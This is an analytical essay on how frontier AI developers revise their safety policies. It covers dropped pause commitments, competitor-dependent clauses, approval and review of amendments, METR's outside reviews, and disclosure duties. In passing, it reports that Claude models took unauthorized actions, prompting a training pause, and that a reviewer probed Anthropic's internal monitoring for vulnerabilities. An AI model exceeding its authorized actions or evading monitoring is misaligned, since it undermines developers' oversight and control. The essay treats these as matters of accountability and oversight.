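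### Thresholds too costly to declare

The other argument for the redesign is that the old policy could have led Anthropic to understate the danger of its models. If a company must stop work for months when a model crosses a threshold, everyone there has a reason to find that the latest model falls just short. Understating the danger is worse than admitting it and going ahead, because the public would not know that it needed to act.

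The temptation to weaken safeguards depends on their cost. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the threshold, but it describes their cost as reasonable. The higher levels might have required security that no company can achieve alone. Anthropic says it could have solved this by defining those levels to make compliance easy, but it rejected the idea as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

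In November 2026, when crossing the threshold for automated research no longer meant an automatic pause, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed it. This fits the argument, but it is only moderate evidence because a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks.

However, the argument doesn't show that Anthropic had to remove the consequences. It could have kept them and let someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, just as the WHO separated the people who summarized the evidence from those who made the recommendation. Few organizations could have made that decision in early 2026, but METR's eleven-week study that autumn shows that an outside group can now do so if the company gives it access.

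Removing a fixed threshold also removes a moment at which people would notice the danger. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that the new approach might have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the risk rises gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

### Karnofsky's defense and the question of broken promises

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. He accepts that the biggest change in the new version was the move away from implied promises to pause. In Mowshowitz's summary, Karnofsky argues that AI companies know too little to choose binding commitments wisely, and that Anthropic chose some of its own badly. He prefers ambitious goals that the company can correct as it learns. He adds that things might be different with broad political support for slowing AI down, but that without it, "overreaching" could have serious downsides.

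Karnofsky says he has written down the circumstances in which he would favor a unilateral pause. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky would not favor one just because model weights couldn't be protected from theft, even once AI was dramatically accelerating research. If Anthropic adopted a list like Karnofsky's as policy, outsiders could at least check whether the listed circumstances had arisen.

Several critics agree that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy. Oliver Habryka, one of the harshest, called it "obviously unworkable" and said the company should never have published it. They complain that people had relied on it. Habryka reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. Employees used it to answer critics and to recruit people worried about safety.

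Anthropic's defenders can reply that the policy always allowed revisions and had included an exception for emergencies since 2023. Williams and Freund say they were less troubled than others partly because this exception meant the promise was never unconditional. But they also fault Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was binding.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, conceded much of this. Thomas wrote that the 2023 text and employees' statements had presented the commitments as far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgment. Thomas also revealed that staff had been discussing something like the new approach since January 2025. Anthropic published two revisions of its policy that spring without telling readers that the central promise was under discussion. A company doesn't need to publish every internal debate,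 but if Anthropic had said in either revision that it was reconsidering the promise, people would have had at least nine months to stop relying on it or argue for keeping it.

Williams and Freund conclude that withdrawing the promise to pause was better than Anthropic's two alternatives. The company could have kept the promise and then either paused, which by its own reasoning would have harmed safety, or used the exception to avoid pausing. Mowshowitz also thanks Anthropic for withdrawing the promise instead of breaking it later. A reader can accept both views and still trust the company's next commitment less.

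### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic's exception was one of several clauses that link a developer's safeguards to what its competitors do. These clauses have become easier to invoke.

| Policy | When the clause applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions |
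| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but must announce it and stay more protective than that developer |
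| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic clearly leads in highly capable AI | Anthropic must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All competitors with such AI, or close to it, can make that argument | Anthropic must match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

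The last three rows come from Appendix A of Anthropic's current policy. Unlike the older clauses, they can only raise Anthropic's safeguards. They also apply only when there is a lot of evidence. In the second scenario, a single competitor without strong safeguards releases Anthropic from the commitment. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four had them would be only about 41 percent, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence that they did.

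The most likely situation falls between the first two scenarios, with several companies close together and at least one careless. In that case, Appendix A doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything.

### How two careful companies can weaken each other's safeguards

A clause that lets a company lower its safeguards to match a rival's can weaken both companies' safeguards, even when both are careful. Suppose companies A and B both have such a clause and safeguards that deserve a score of 10. Neither publishes all the details, since attackers could use them, so each underestimates the other's safeguards by 10 percent. A reviews its policy first, estimates B's safeguards at 9, and lowers its own to 9. B then estimates A's at 8.1 and lowers its own to 8.1.

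OpenAI's clause is stricter because it requires the company to stay more protective than the rival. The right-hand column of the table shows what happens if each company stays 5 percent above the level of protection it sees in the other.

| Move | Company that moves | Score if it matches what it sees | Score if it stays 5 percent above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | A | 9.0 | 9.5 |
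| 2 | B | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| 3 | A | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| 4 | B | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| 10 | B | 3.5 | 5.7 |

Both companies follow their own rules, and each believes the other moved first. The extra margin is smaller than the error, so it only slows the decline. To stop the decline, both would have to stay at least 11 percent above the level they observe. OpenAI's condition about overall risk may not help much either. If the company compares each step with the level just before it, every step looks small, even though ten of them remove more than 40 percent of the protection. To detect the total loss, it would have to compare each step with the original level.

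A fixed minimum would also stop the decline. Anthropic has set one by promising to maintain the ASL-3 protections regardless of what others do. If both companies had a minimum of 8, neither could go lower, however badly it misjudged the other. Alternatively, an outside body could inspect both companies in confidence and tell each the other's true score. A would then see at the first step that the other company's score was 10, and would have no reason to lower its own.

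A similar decline could begin under Anthropic's current policy, which lets the company justify going ahead in a Risk Report partly on the grounds that other companies' models already pose much of the risk. If Anthropic and OpenAI each cited the other's models, both could continue while the total danger rose. Before relying on this argument, Anthropic must compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The decision also needs approval from above the chief executive.

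### The pause of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company was voluntarily slowing down. News reports described the announcement differently, partly because it involved more than one measure. Eadicicco reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also mentions paused launches but distinguishes them from a delay in pretraining, the long first stage of building a model.

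In the essay passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, "from November to January", mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He says no incident prompted the delay. It applies only to pretraining that model and does not withdraw any model that Anthropic already sells.

Anthropic can extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", Amodei said (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That condition sets a date for a decision but lets Anthropic decide what counts as satisfactory. Eadicicco says the release pause is meant to let safety measures keep up with development, which gives no date.

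In August, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it paused some training after its models took unauthorized actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job.

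*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the November announcement also included moving more than 100 further employees to safety and security work. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a significantly stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

### What a voluntary pause can replace

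The pause is evidence against the most cynical reading of the February rewrite, that Anthropic dropped its promise because it would never slow down. Anthropic even delayed training largely to protect its model weights, a reason Karnofsky had apparently thought was not enough.

It also weakens the claim that a company can't afford to slow down alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, and OpenAI wrote within hours that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model (Deutscher 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*). OpenAI may have decided this independently, and a six-month delay would harm a company far more than a six-week one. Still, Anthropic's main rival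 did not use the opportunity to speed up, at least publicly.

In September, Fortune (2026) had already described the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety. Some people in the industry attributed the companies' earlier pauses to an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. Such pressure can work without a written promise, but it may fade when public attention shifts.

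In April, Mowshowitz had said that if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly", he would publicly admit he had been wrong to expect it to go ahead almost regardless of the risk. Six weeks is probably too short to qualify. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had really paused at all. It might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the following weeks on later stages of their training anyway. To tell, outsiders would need to know when the next pretraining run was originally due to start and whether the computers reserved for it stood idle.

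Even a costly voluntary pause does less than a promise made in advance. Rivals could not plan around this pause, because nobody outside the company knew it was coming. In June, Anthropic itself had argued that an industry-wide pause would need the leading companies to take part and to have a credible way to show that they had slowed down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Scientific American). When a company publishes its conditions for stopping, its rivals have something to match and verify.

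Under the old promise, Anthropic would also have had to stay paused until the required safeguards were ready, even if that took a year. Now it can resume in January with any level of security it considers sufficient. It could restore some of the old constraint by adding its criteria for resuming to the roadmap before then. If it missed those criteria and decided to lower them, it would have to explain why, and the original version would stay in the archive.

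## Who approves a change and who checks it

When a developer approves a model's release, it applies its safety framework's existing rules to one model, but when it approves an amendment, it changes the rules for every later model. Amendments matter more in the long run, but most of the outside checks introduced in 2026 concern how developers apply their rules.

| Decision | Who drafts | Who advises | Who decides |
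|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: change to the policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board of directors |
| Anthropic: Risk Report, and plans based on it | Internal experts | Other staff, and usually outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI: framework changes and releases | OpenAI staff | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee |
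| Google DeepMind: decisions under the framework | Not named | Not named | "The appropriate governance function" |

### Two routes at Anthropic

Anthropic has made its policy harder to change than to apply. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, can normally approve a Risk Report and the development plans that depend on it without the board's approval, and they tell the board afterwards. They need the board's approval before they can amend the policy.

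The Responsible Scaling Officer has several conflicting jobs. The officer proposes amendments, approves decisions about models, decides what the policy means, and receives some of the staff's reports of possible breaches. Staff can also report to another executive, or to a director if the report concerns the officer. Someone who applies a rule every week is well placed to notice its flaws, but also knows which launch the rule is delaying.

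The power to interpret the policy also lets the officer bypass the board. If the officer decides that an ambiguous clause doesn't cover a certain case, the board has no amendment to approve. Anthropic could have settled the meaning of "doubling the rate of progress" this way in April 2026. It amended the text instead, which at least let the directors and the public see the change.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can refuse

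The chief executive and the officer work for the company, and the directors are responsible for its finances. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to be more independent. When Anthropic introduced it in 2023, the trustees had no financial stake in the company and were due to gain, over time, the power to elect most of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders could still change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

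The April 29, 2026 revision of the policy gave the Trust three things:

- It can request an outside review of a Risk Report, or of part of one.
- It must approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers.
- It gets regular briefings, which had not been a formal requirement before.

These powers are useful, but they all concern Risk Reports and the risks of particular models. When Anthropic wants to change the policy, the board only has to consult the Trust. It can adopt a new threshold even if the trustees think it is too high. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the trustees' advice, so outsiders might never learn that they had objected.

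The Trust does have a veto in one situation. If Anthropic's case for going ahead with a model relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. But only the policy grants this veto, and the board can amend the policy after consulting the Trust, so it could remove the veto even if the trustees objected.

The trustees could respond by electing different directors. That threat probably makes the board listen, but replacing directors is a drastic way to settle a disagreement over one threshold, and the amendment would be in force in the meantime. A veto over amendments would let the Trust stop a single bad change without a fight over control of the company.

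### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and can suggest its own. It approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm and are the basis for the thresholds. But OpenAI's top management can reject the group's recommendations on safeguards. The group's members may be capable and sincere, but they all work for a company that loses money when a release is late.

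The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. In 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. For a change to the framework, letting the committee step in is a weaker check than requiring its approval beforehand, because the committee must first notice the problem and then decide to overrule management.

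Nobody outside Google can follow how an amendment to Google DeepMind's framework goes from draft to approval. The February 2025 version named an AGI Safety Council that would periodically review how the company carried out the framework, but the current version names no committee. Google may well have a careful procedure, but readers can't tell who could have rejected the April 2026 changes or whether anyone tried to.

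### Outside review on paper

When Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report, the reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, and they may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They must also judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.

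The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review, and their superiors, can't have one either, and they can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there.

However, Anthropic only has to hold such a review if the public report leaves out important evidence and covers a model that Anthropic itself has judged to be over the threshold for automated research. This is circular, because that judgment is one of the main things a reviewer would want to check. In August 2026 Anthropic concluded that its models were just short of the threshold, so the policy didn't require a review of that report. The Trust's new power helps because the trustees can ask for a review whatever Anthropic has concluded.

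The timing is also a weakness. The reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and by then the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board and the Trust look at the report, and may require this later.

Anthropic has since told investors that it has met the threshold. Its next Risk Report is due by February 2027 and could be the first subject to the compulsory terms if the public version is heavily redacted.

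### METR's terms in October and November

METR has done most of the outside reviews of Anthropic's reports. Its two most recent rounds both covered the August Risk Report and related evidence, but on quite different terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their October review as relatively lightweight. In the November round, METR assessed research speed and reviewed the Risk Report's section on it.

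| | October 20 | November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal Risk Report and nothing else | The private Risk Report, internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and about 15 interviews |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto publication, or redact any part | Redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative about research speed |
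| What METR disclosed | It made minor edits after Anthropic's feedback but changed no conclusions | That Anthropic had made redactions, and which ones mattered to its conclusions |

METR took no payment for the November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyze data. METR generally relies on donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a lot of free access to their models. A company could withdraw that access from a reviewer it disliked, which gives the company some leverage, though much less than if it paid the reviewers' salaries.

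The October terms look worse than they turned out to be in practice, since the review appeared in full. The main danger of a veto is that it can keep critical reviews from the public. If a developer commissions five reviews and blocks the two critical ones, the public sees three honest, favorable reviews and gets a false impression. To be sure that the published reviews were typical, readers would need to know how many others Anthropic had commissioned and whether it had blocked any.

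In November METR saw far more but could publish less of it. Lorica notes that METR still could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. About two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks assessing a leading company's research operation, which is roughly half a year of one person's work.

Both rounds were also late. The August report described Anthropic's models as of July 15. METR's reviews came out 97 and 113 days after that date, and Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in between.

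### What a redacted review can establish

According to METR, Anthropic said the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is fairly convincing here, because detailed evidence of how AI speeds up research could also show others how to speed it up, and so bring about the danger that the threshold covers. It would be much less convincing for evidence about, say, how experts rated a model's help with chemistry.

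Heavy redaction can also be avoided. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Even a heavily redacted review can show whether a company's public statements match its internal ones. METR read both versions of the August report and revealed that the private one expressed less confidence that progress had not yet doubled, which readers could not have learned from the public version. Earlier in the year, METR's criticism of the February Risk Report also led to changes in that report. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that took account of the corrections Anthropic was planning, and promised to publish another if the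 corrected report contained anything that materially affected its opinions.

Readers still can't check whether METR drew the right conclusion from the hidden evidence, so they have to trust its judgment as well as its honesty. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were quite unsure how to put it together. If METR were only reporting a simple fact, such as that a redacted page contained the number 1.97, readers would only have to trust its honesty.

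In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argued against relying on judgment in this way and called for outside investigators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can. Companies could then copy safety practices that work for their rivals. Independent scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain little from faster progress, could help set standards. Outsiders could also tell whether an evaluator is good or just friendly to the company.

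Cotra gave METR's August investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face as an example, and told readers who had studied it carefully that their interpretation was "about as good as mine". METR's November assessment could not put its readers in the same position, because Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence.

A second team with the same confidential access could make up for some of this. Suppose a reader starts with no opinion and thinks METR interprets such evidence correctly 80 percent of the time. The reader should then be 80 percent confident in METR's verdict. If an equally reliable team independently reached the same verdict, that confidence should rise to about 94 percent, because both teams would be right 64 percent of the time and both wrong only 4 percent. The gain would be smaller if Anthropic had chosen what both teams saw, since the same omission could mislead both.

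In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it may give different sections of a Risk Report to different reviewers, as long as each section has at least one reviewer. This brings in more expertise, since a biologist can take the biology section, but only one reviewer might then check the hardest judgments.

### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who are generally considered to have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority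 METR has over it.

The complaint about social ties has some merit, because Anthropic's criteria exclude housemates and partners but not friends, former colleagues, or people who share office space. Still, METR's published work is better evidence of its candor than where its office is, and that work suggests it is willing to criticize Anthropic. METR disagreed publicly with Anthropic about how to describe the research threshold, and criticized the argument in the February report. METR says one of its staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

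METR may soon have less trouble with staffing, because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Gyges' point about authority is the hardest to answer, because METR can publish a disagreement but can't delay a model or refuse an amendment, and Anthropic decides whether to invite it back.

If METR ever reviewed changes to frameworks, it would also have an intellectual stake in the outcome, because it helped develop the idea of tying safeguards to measured capabilities. It published an essay in favor of such policies a week after Anthropic adopted the first one. METR might be too attached to thresholds to recommend dropping them, even if something else worked better. Medical panels treat something similar as a conflict of interest when a member has built a career on a particular treatment. This possible bias is a reason to include other reviewers alongside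 METR.

### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison somewhat overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

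Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and share their conclusions. The October review of the Risk Report predated these terms, and METR expects different terms in future.

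In September Anthropic and other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Anthropic says the accord includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, the deadline set by the task force. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before there are standards for what they should check.

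As described so far, both arrangements are about compliance, and neither includes judging whether an amendment is a good idea. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to verify that companies follow their safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess models and how companies train them. Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but the review expressly excludes the substance of the company's decisions.

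A compliance auditor can miss that a rule has been weakened. An auditor in 2024 would have caught that Anthropic's tests were three days late. Once the company had doubled the allowed interval between tests, the same pace would have passed easily, and the auditor's report would have improved only because the rule was looser.

Cotra raises the more basic objection that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify. An auditor can check whether a company published a report on time, but can't easily check whether it kept a promise to make a "strong argument".

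Embedded evaluators could still be very useful for judging amendments, because they can see how a change came about. An evaluator with an employee's access could look up when Anthropic began drafting its July revision of the research threshold and publish the date without revealing trade secrets. Anthropic would only have to include reviewing amendments in the evaluators' task and let them report what they found.

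### "Only the developer knows enough"

The WHO's COVID-19 panel kept members with conflicts of interest in the minority. Under that rule, none of the three companies could write its own framework. Every member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would have a conflict by a medical panel's standards.

The companies can reasonably reply that outsiders don't know enough to write these rules. Developers see new abilities months before anyone else and learn from experience which tests work. Even after weeks inside Anthropic, METR remained very unsure how much research had sped up. An outside panel in 2023 might easily have locked in the sixfold safety buffer, which it turned out nobody could measure.

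But drug companies also know more about their products than anyone else, and they don't write the medical guidelines. They run trials and hand over the data, and other people decide what to recommend. Developers' knowledge is a good reason to let them draft and explain amendments, but a much weaker reason to let them approve those amendments, since judging a proposal takes less knowledge than inventing one.

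The developer's advantage also varies from one part of a framework to another. Anthropic's staff surely know best which biology tests have become too easy for its models. Biosecurity experts and governments probably know more than the company does about whether a shortage of top specialists is what holds back weapons programs, since that depends on facts outside AI development. Working at an AI company gives nobody special authority to decide how large a risk of catastrophe the public should bear, because that is not a technical question.

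An outside panel could be slow, and a veto over every amendment would delay urgent improvements along with bad changes. A company could avoid much of this delay by letting its own staff tighten rules immediately and asking for outside approval only to loosen them. Someone other than the drafter would then have to decide whether each amendment tightened or loosened the rules. Anthropic, for example, described its revision of April 2, 2026 as "mostly clarificatory", although the revision ruled out a reading that made the research threshold easier to reach.

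Anthropic already accepts part of this argument. Its policy says that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. But Anthropic has not yet given any third party a say in changes to the policy.

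## What must be published about a change

People outside a company can judge an amendment to its safety framework only if they can find out what changed and why. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ a lot in how much they publish about their changes. Since January 2026 the law has set some minimum requirements, but a company has some choice over which of its documents they apply to.

### From a replaced file to reasons with evidence

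At a minimum, a developer can replace the old file with the new one at the same web address. Readers can then see the current rules, but anyone who didn't save the old file can't tell which rules were removed. The table shows what each further step adds.

| What the developer publishes | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|
| The new text only | The current rules |
| The old versions as well | Any change, by comparing two long documents line by line |
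| A changelog | The changes the developer thought worth listing |
| A redline | Every change in the wording |
| Reasons and evidence for each change | Whether the change was a good idea |

Suppose a developer promises to test "every model before release" and later changes this to "models before release, where appropriate". It could truthfully write in its changelog that it had "clarified the scope of testing". A redline would show that it had deleted "every" and added an exception.

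Redlines have weaknesses too. They mark a corrected comma and a deleted promise the same way, so a reader of a heavily edited text can miss the deletion. They also don't show when a change in one passage alters the effect of another. For example, Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses its threshold for automated research, and it uses the term in its rules on outside review and on delaying development. When it made the threshold harder to cross in July 2026, it also made those rules harder to trigger, even where their wording stayed the same. Readers need a changelog to explain such effects and a redline to check that the changelog is complete.

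### Anthropic's redlines

At the start of July 2026, Anthropic offered redlines for four of its seven revisions (v2.2, v3.1, v3.2 and v3.3) but not for v2.0, v2.1 or v3.0. Readers could therefore see every changed word in a revision that amended one footnote, but not in the February 2026 rewrite, which withdrew the policy's central promise.

For a complete rewrite, a list of the old commitments would have helped more than a redline, which would have been almost useless because nearly every line would have been marked. The list would have needed to show whether Anthropic had kept, reworded, moved or dropped each commitment, including the duty to reconsider all thresholds after an upgrade of safeguards. Anthropic's changelog entry for the rewrite is only 21 words, while its entry for the amended footnote is about 115.

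The missing redline for v2.1, in March 2025, is harder to excuse because Anthropic itself called the changes minor. On its updates page, Anthropic said it had adopted a commitment to reconsider its thresholds after each upgrade, but didn't mention that this replaced an older, stricter rule requiring it to define the tests for the next safety level in advance. It explained the replacement in the changelog at the back of the policy, but someone who read only the updates page would have thought it had added a commitment without dropping one.

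The two accounts of the April 2, 2026 revision don't match either. Anthropic described two updates on the web page and three in the changelog. The extra one concerned its use of staff feedback on Risk Reports. The omission is probably an oversight, and readers who doubt that can check the redline.

Anthropic's changelog entry for July 2026 is much better. It lists five changes and explains most of them, with a full argument for excluding a constant pace of progress from the research threshold. It still gives no evidence, such as how existing models would be judged under the old and new wordings.

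Anthropic has committed to publishing each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, and to recording the differences in the changelog. It has not committed to producing redlines, giving reasons or announcing changes in advance. It could therefore drop these practices, which are the better parts of its record, without amending its policy.

### What OpenAI's list left out

OpenAI appended a list of changes to its 2025 framework. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, compared the framework with the previous version and warned readers not to rely on the list because it was incomplete.

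One alleged omission is the change to the testing of fine-tuned models, which Steven Adler criticized. Fortune (2025) reported that Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but was "overall happy" to see the update, which OpenAI was not strictly required to make.

The two texts support Adler's claim about the requirement. In the 2023 version, OpenAI planned to test both the base models and models fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. In the 2025 version, it narrowed this requirement but did not abolish it, and it could have explained this change in one line of its list.

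Other changes in the same revision would have been hard to judge even with a redline. In 2023, as Mowshowitz quotes the text, a model was High in autonomy if it could do new, open-ended machine-learning tasks on OpenAI's working code well enough to mark a significant step toward self-improvement. In 2025, a model was High in self-improvement if, relative to a 2024 baseline, it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

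OpenAI's old definition of the threshold describes what a model can do by itself, while the new one describes how much it helps people. A model could meet either definition without meeting the other. OpenAI also chose 2024 as the baseline, so the new definition doesn't count the help its researchers were already getting from AI that year. A redline would show the changes in wording, but not whether the threshold had risen. OpenAI could have made that clear by rating its current models under both definitions.

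### Google DeepMind's added note

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI, points out that the April 2026 version is the only one Google DeepMind published without a press release. The company instead added a short note near the end of an older post, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). That post is still dated September 2025 and begins with the announcement that the company is publishing the third version "today".

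The note has two sentences, one introducing the new lower tier of thresholds and the other mentioning more detail on risk management. It leaves out the higher recommended security, the merger of misalignment with AI research, and the narrower promise to reassess updated models.

The note also leaves out the security improvement, which would have made the company look good, so the omissions don't look like an attempt to hide bad news. But people who had read the post in September had no reason to open it again in April. The GovAI analysis, which calls the new version an improvement overall, explained much of what Google DeepMind could have explained itself.

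### Redactions and the 200 employees

The reasons given for a change are less useful when readers can't see the evidence for them. Much of Anthropic's evidence appears in its Risk Reports, and in July 2026 the company changed two rules about who can read them in full.

The first change requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public version of a report. Anthropic also aims to give a brief reason for each one, though it warns that many of these reasons will be very general. Readers can then at least tell that something has been removed, and ask an outside reviewer about it. Anthropic's previous report had already met this standard, so the change turned a good practice into a commitment.

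The second change restricts access inside the company. Anthropic used to share the unredacted report with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share that report with at least 200 employees, and the other staff with regular clearance get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic said some information is important to its risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate widely, especially as the company grows. This concern is fair, as it was when Anthropic removed evidence on research speed from METR's November assessment.

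Anthropic's leaders and the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether redactions are serious enough to count toward a required outside review. Anthropic also relies on employees as a check, noting that the many who have the full report can object if the public version hides too much.

Suppose each reader has a 1 percent chance of spotting a misleading redaction and speaking up. With 200 readers, the chance that at least one does so is about 87 percent, so restricting access to that number makes little difference. If each reader's chance is only 0.1 percent, because the problem is subtle or speaking up is uncomfortable, the chance that at least one speaks up is about 18 percent with 200 readers and 86 percent with 2,000. These figures assume that the readers act independently and have similar knowledge. Anthropic chooses the 200, so how well this check works depends a lot on whether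 it includes people from outside the teams whose work the report assesses.

The number is also fixed at 200, which is one in ten people at a company of 2,000 but one in fifty at a company of 10,000. The new duty to disclose redactions doesn't cover the version for ordinary staff, so Anthropic's policy doesn't guarantee that they will know what has been removed from it.

### What California requires

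California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. Three of the requirements concern revision:

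- The framework must describe how the developer revisits and updates it, including any criteria that trigger an update.
- The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate".
- After a "material modification", the developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

A developer doesn't have to announce a review that changes nothing, so the yearly review has the same weakness as the one OpenAI set for itself.

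The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", so the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. A sensible test would be whether the change could alter what the developer has to do about a model it already has or expects to build soon. By that test, Anthropic's April 2026 edit to its research threshold was material, because it ruled out a reading under which a model might already have crossed the threshold. But a company that saw such a change to its legal framework as a clarification, as Anthropic mostly saw its edit, could argue that it didn't have to publish a justification.

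The law doesn't define "justification" either. A company might offer half a sentence, as Anthropic did for its novel-weapons threshold, and consider the duty met. The law doesn't require it to publish evidence, a redline of the changes or the old version.

The deadline also allows a developer to act before the public knows about a change. A developer could loosen a threshold, release a model under the new rule 27 days later, and still have three days left to publish the change. OpenAI released Astra that quickly after its first announcement. The developer would have to summarize its risk assessment by the time it released the model, and a careful reader might notice the new threshold from that summary.

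SB 53 also limits redactions to what is necessary to protect a company's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule for Risk Reports, which gives an open-ended list of possible reasons for redaction.

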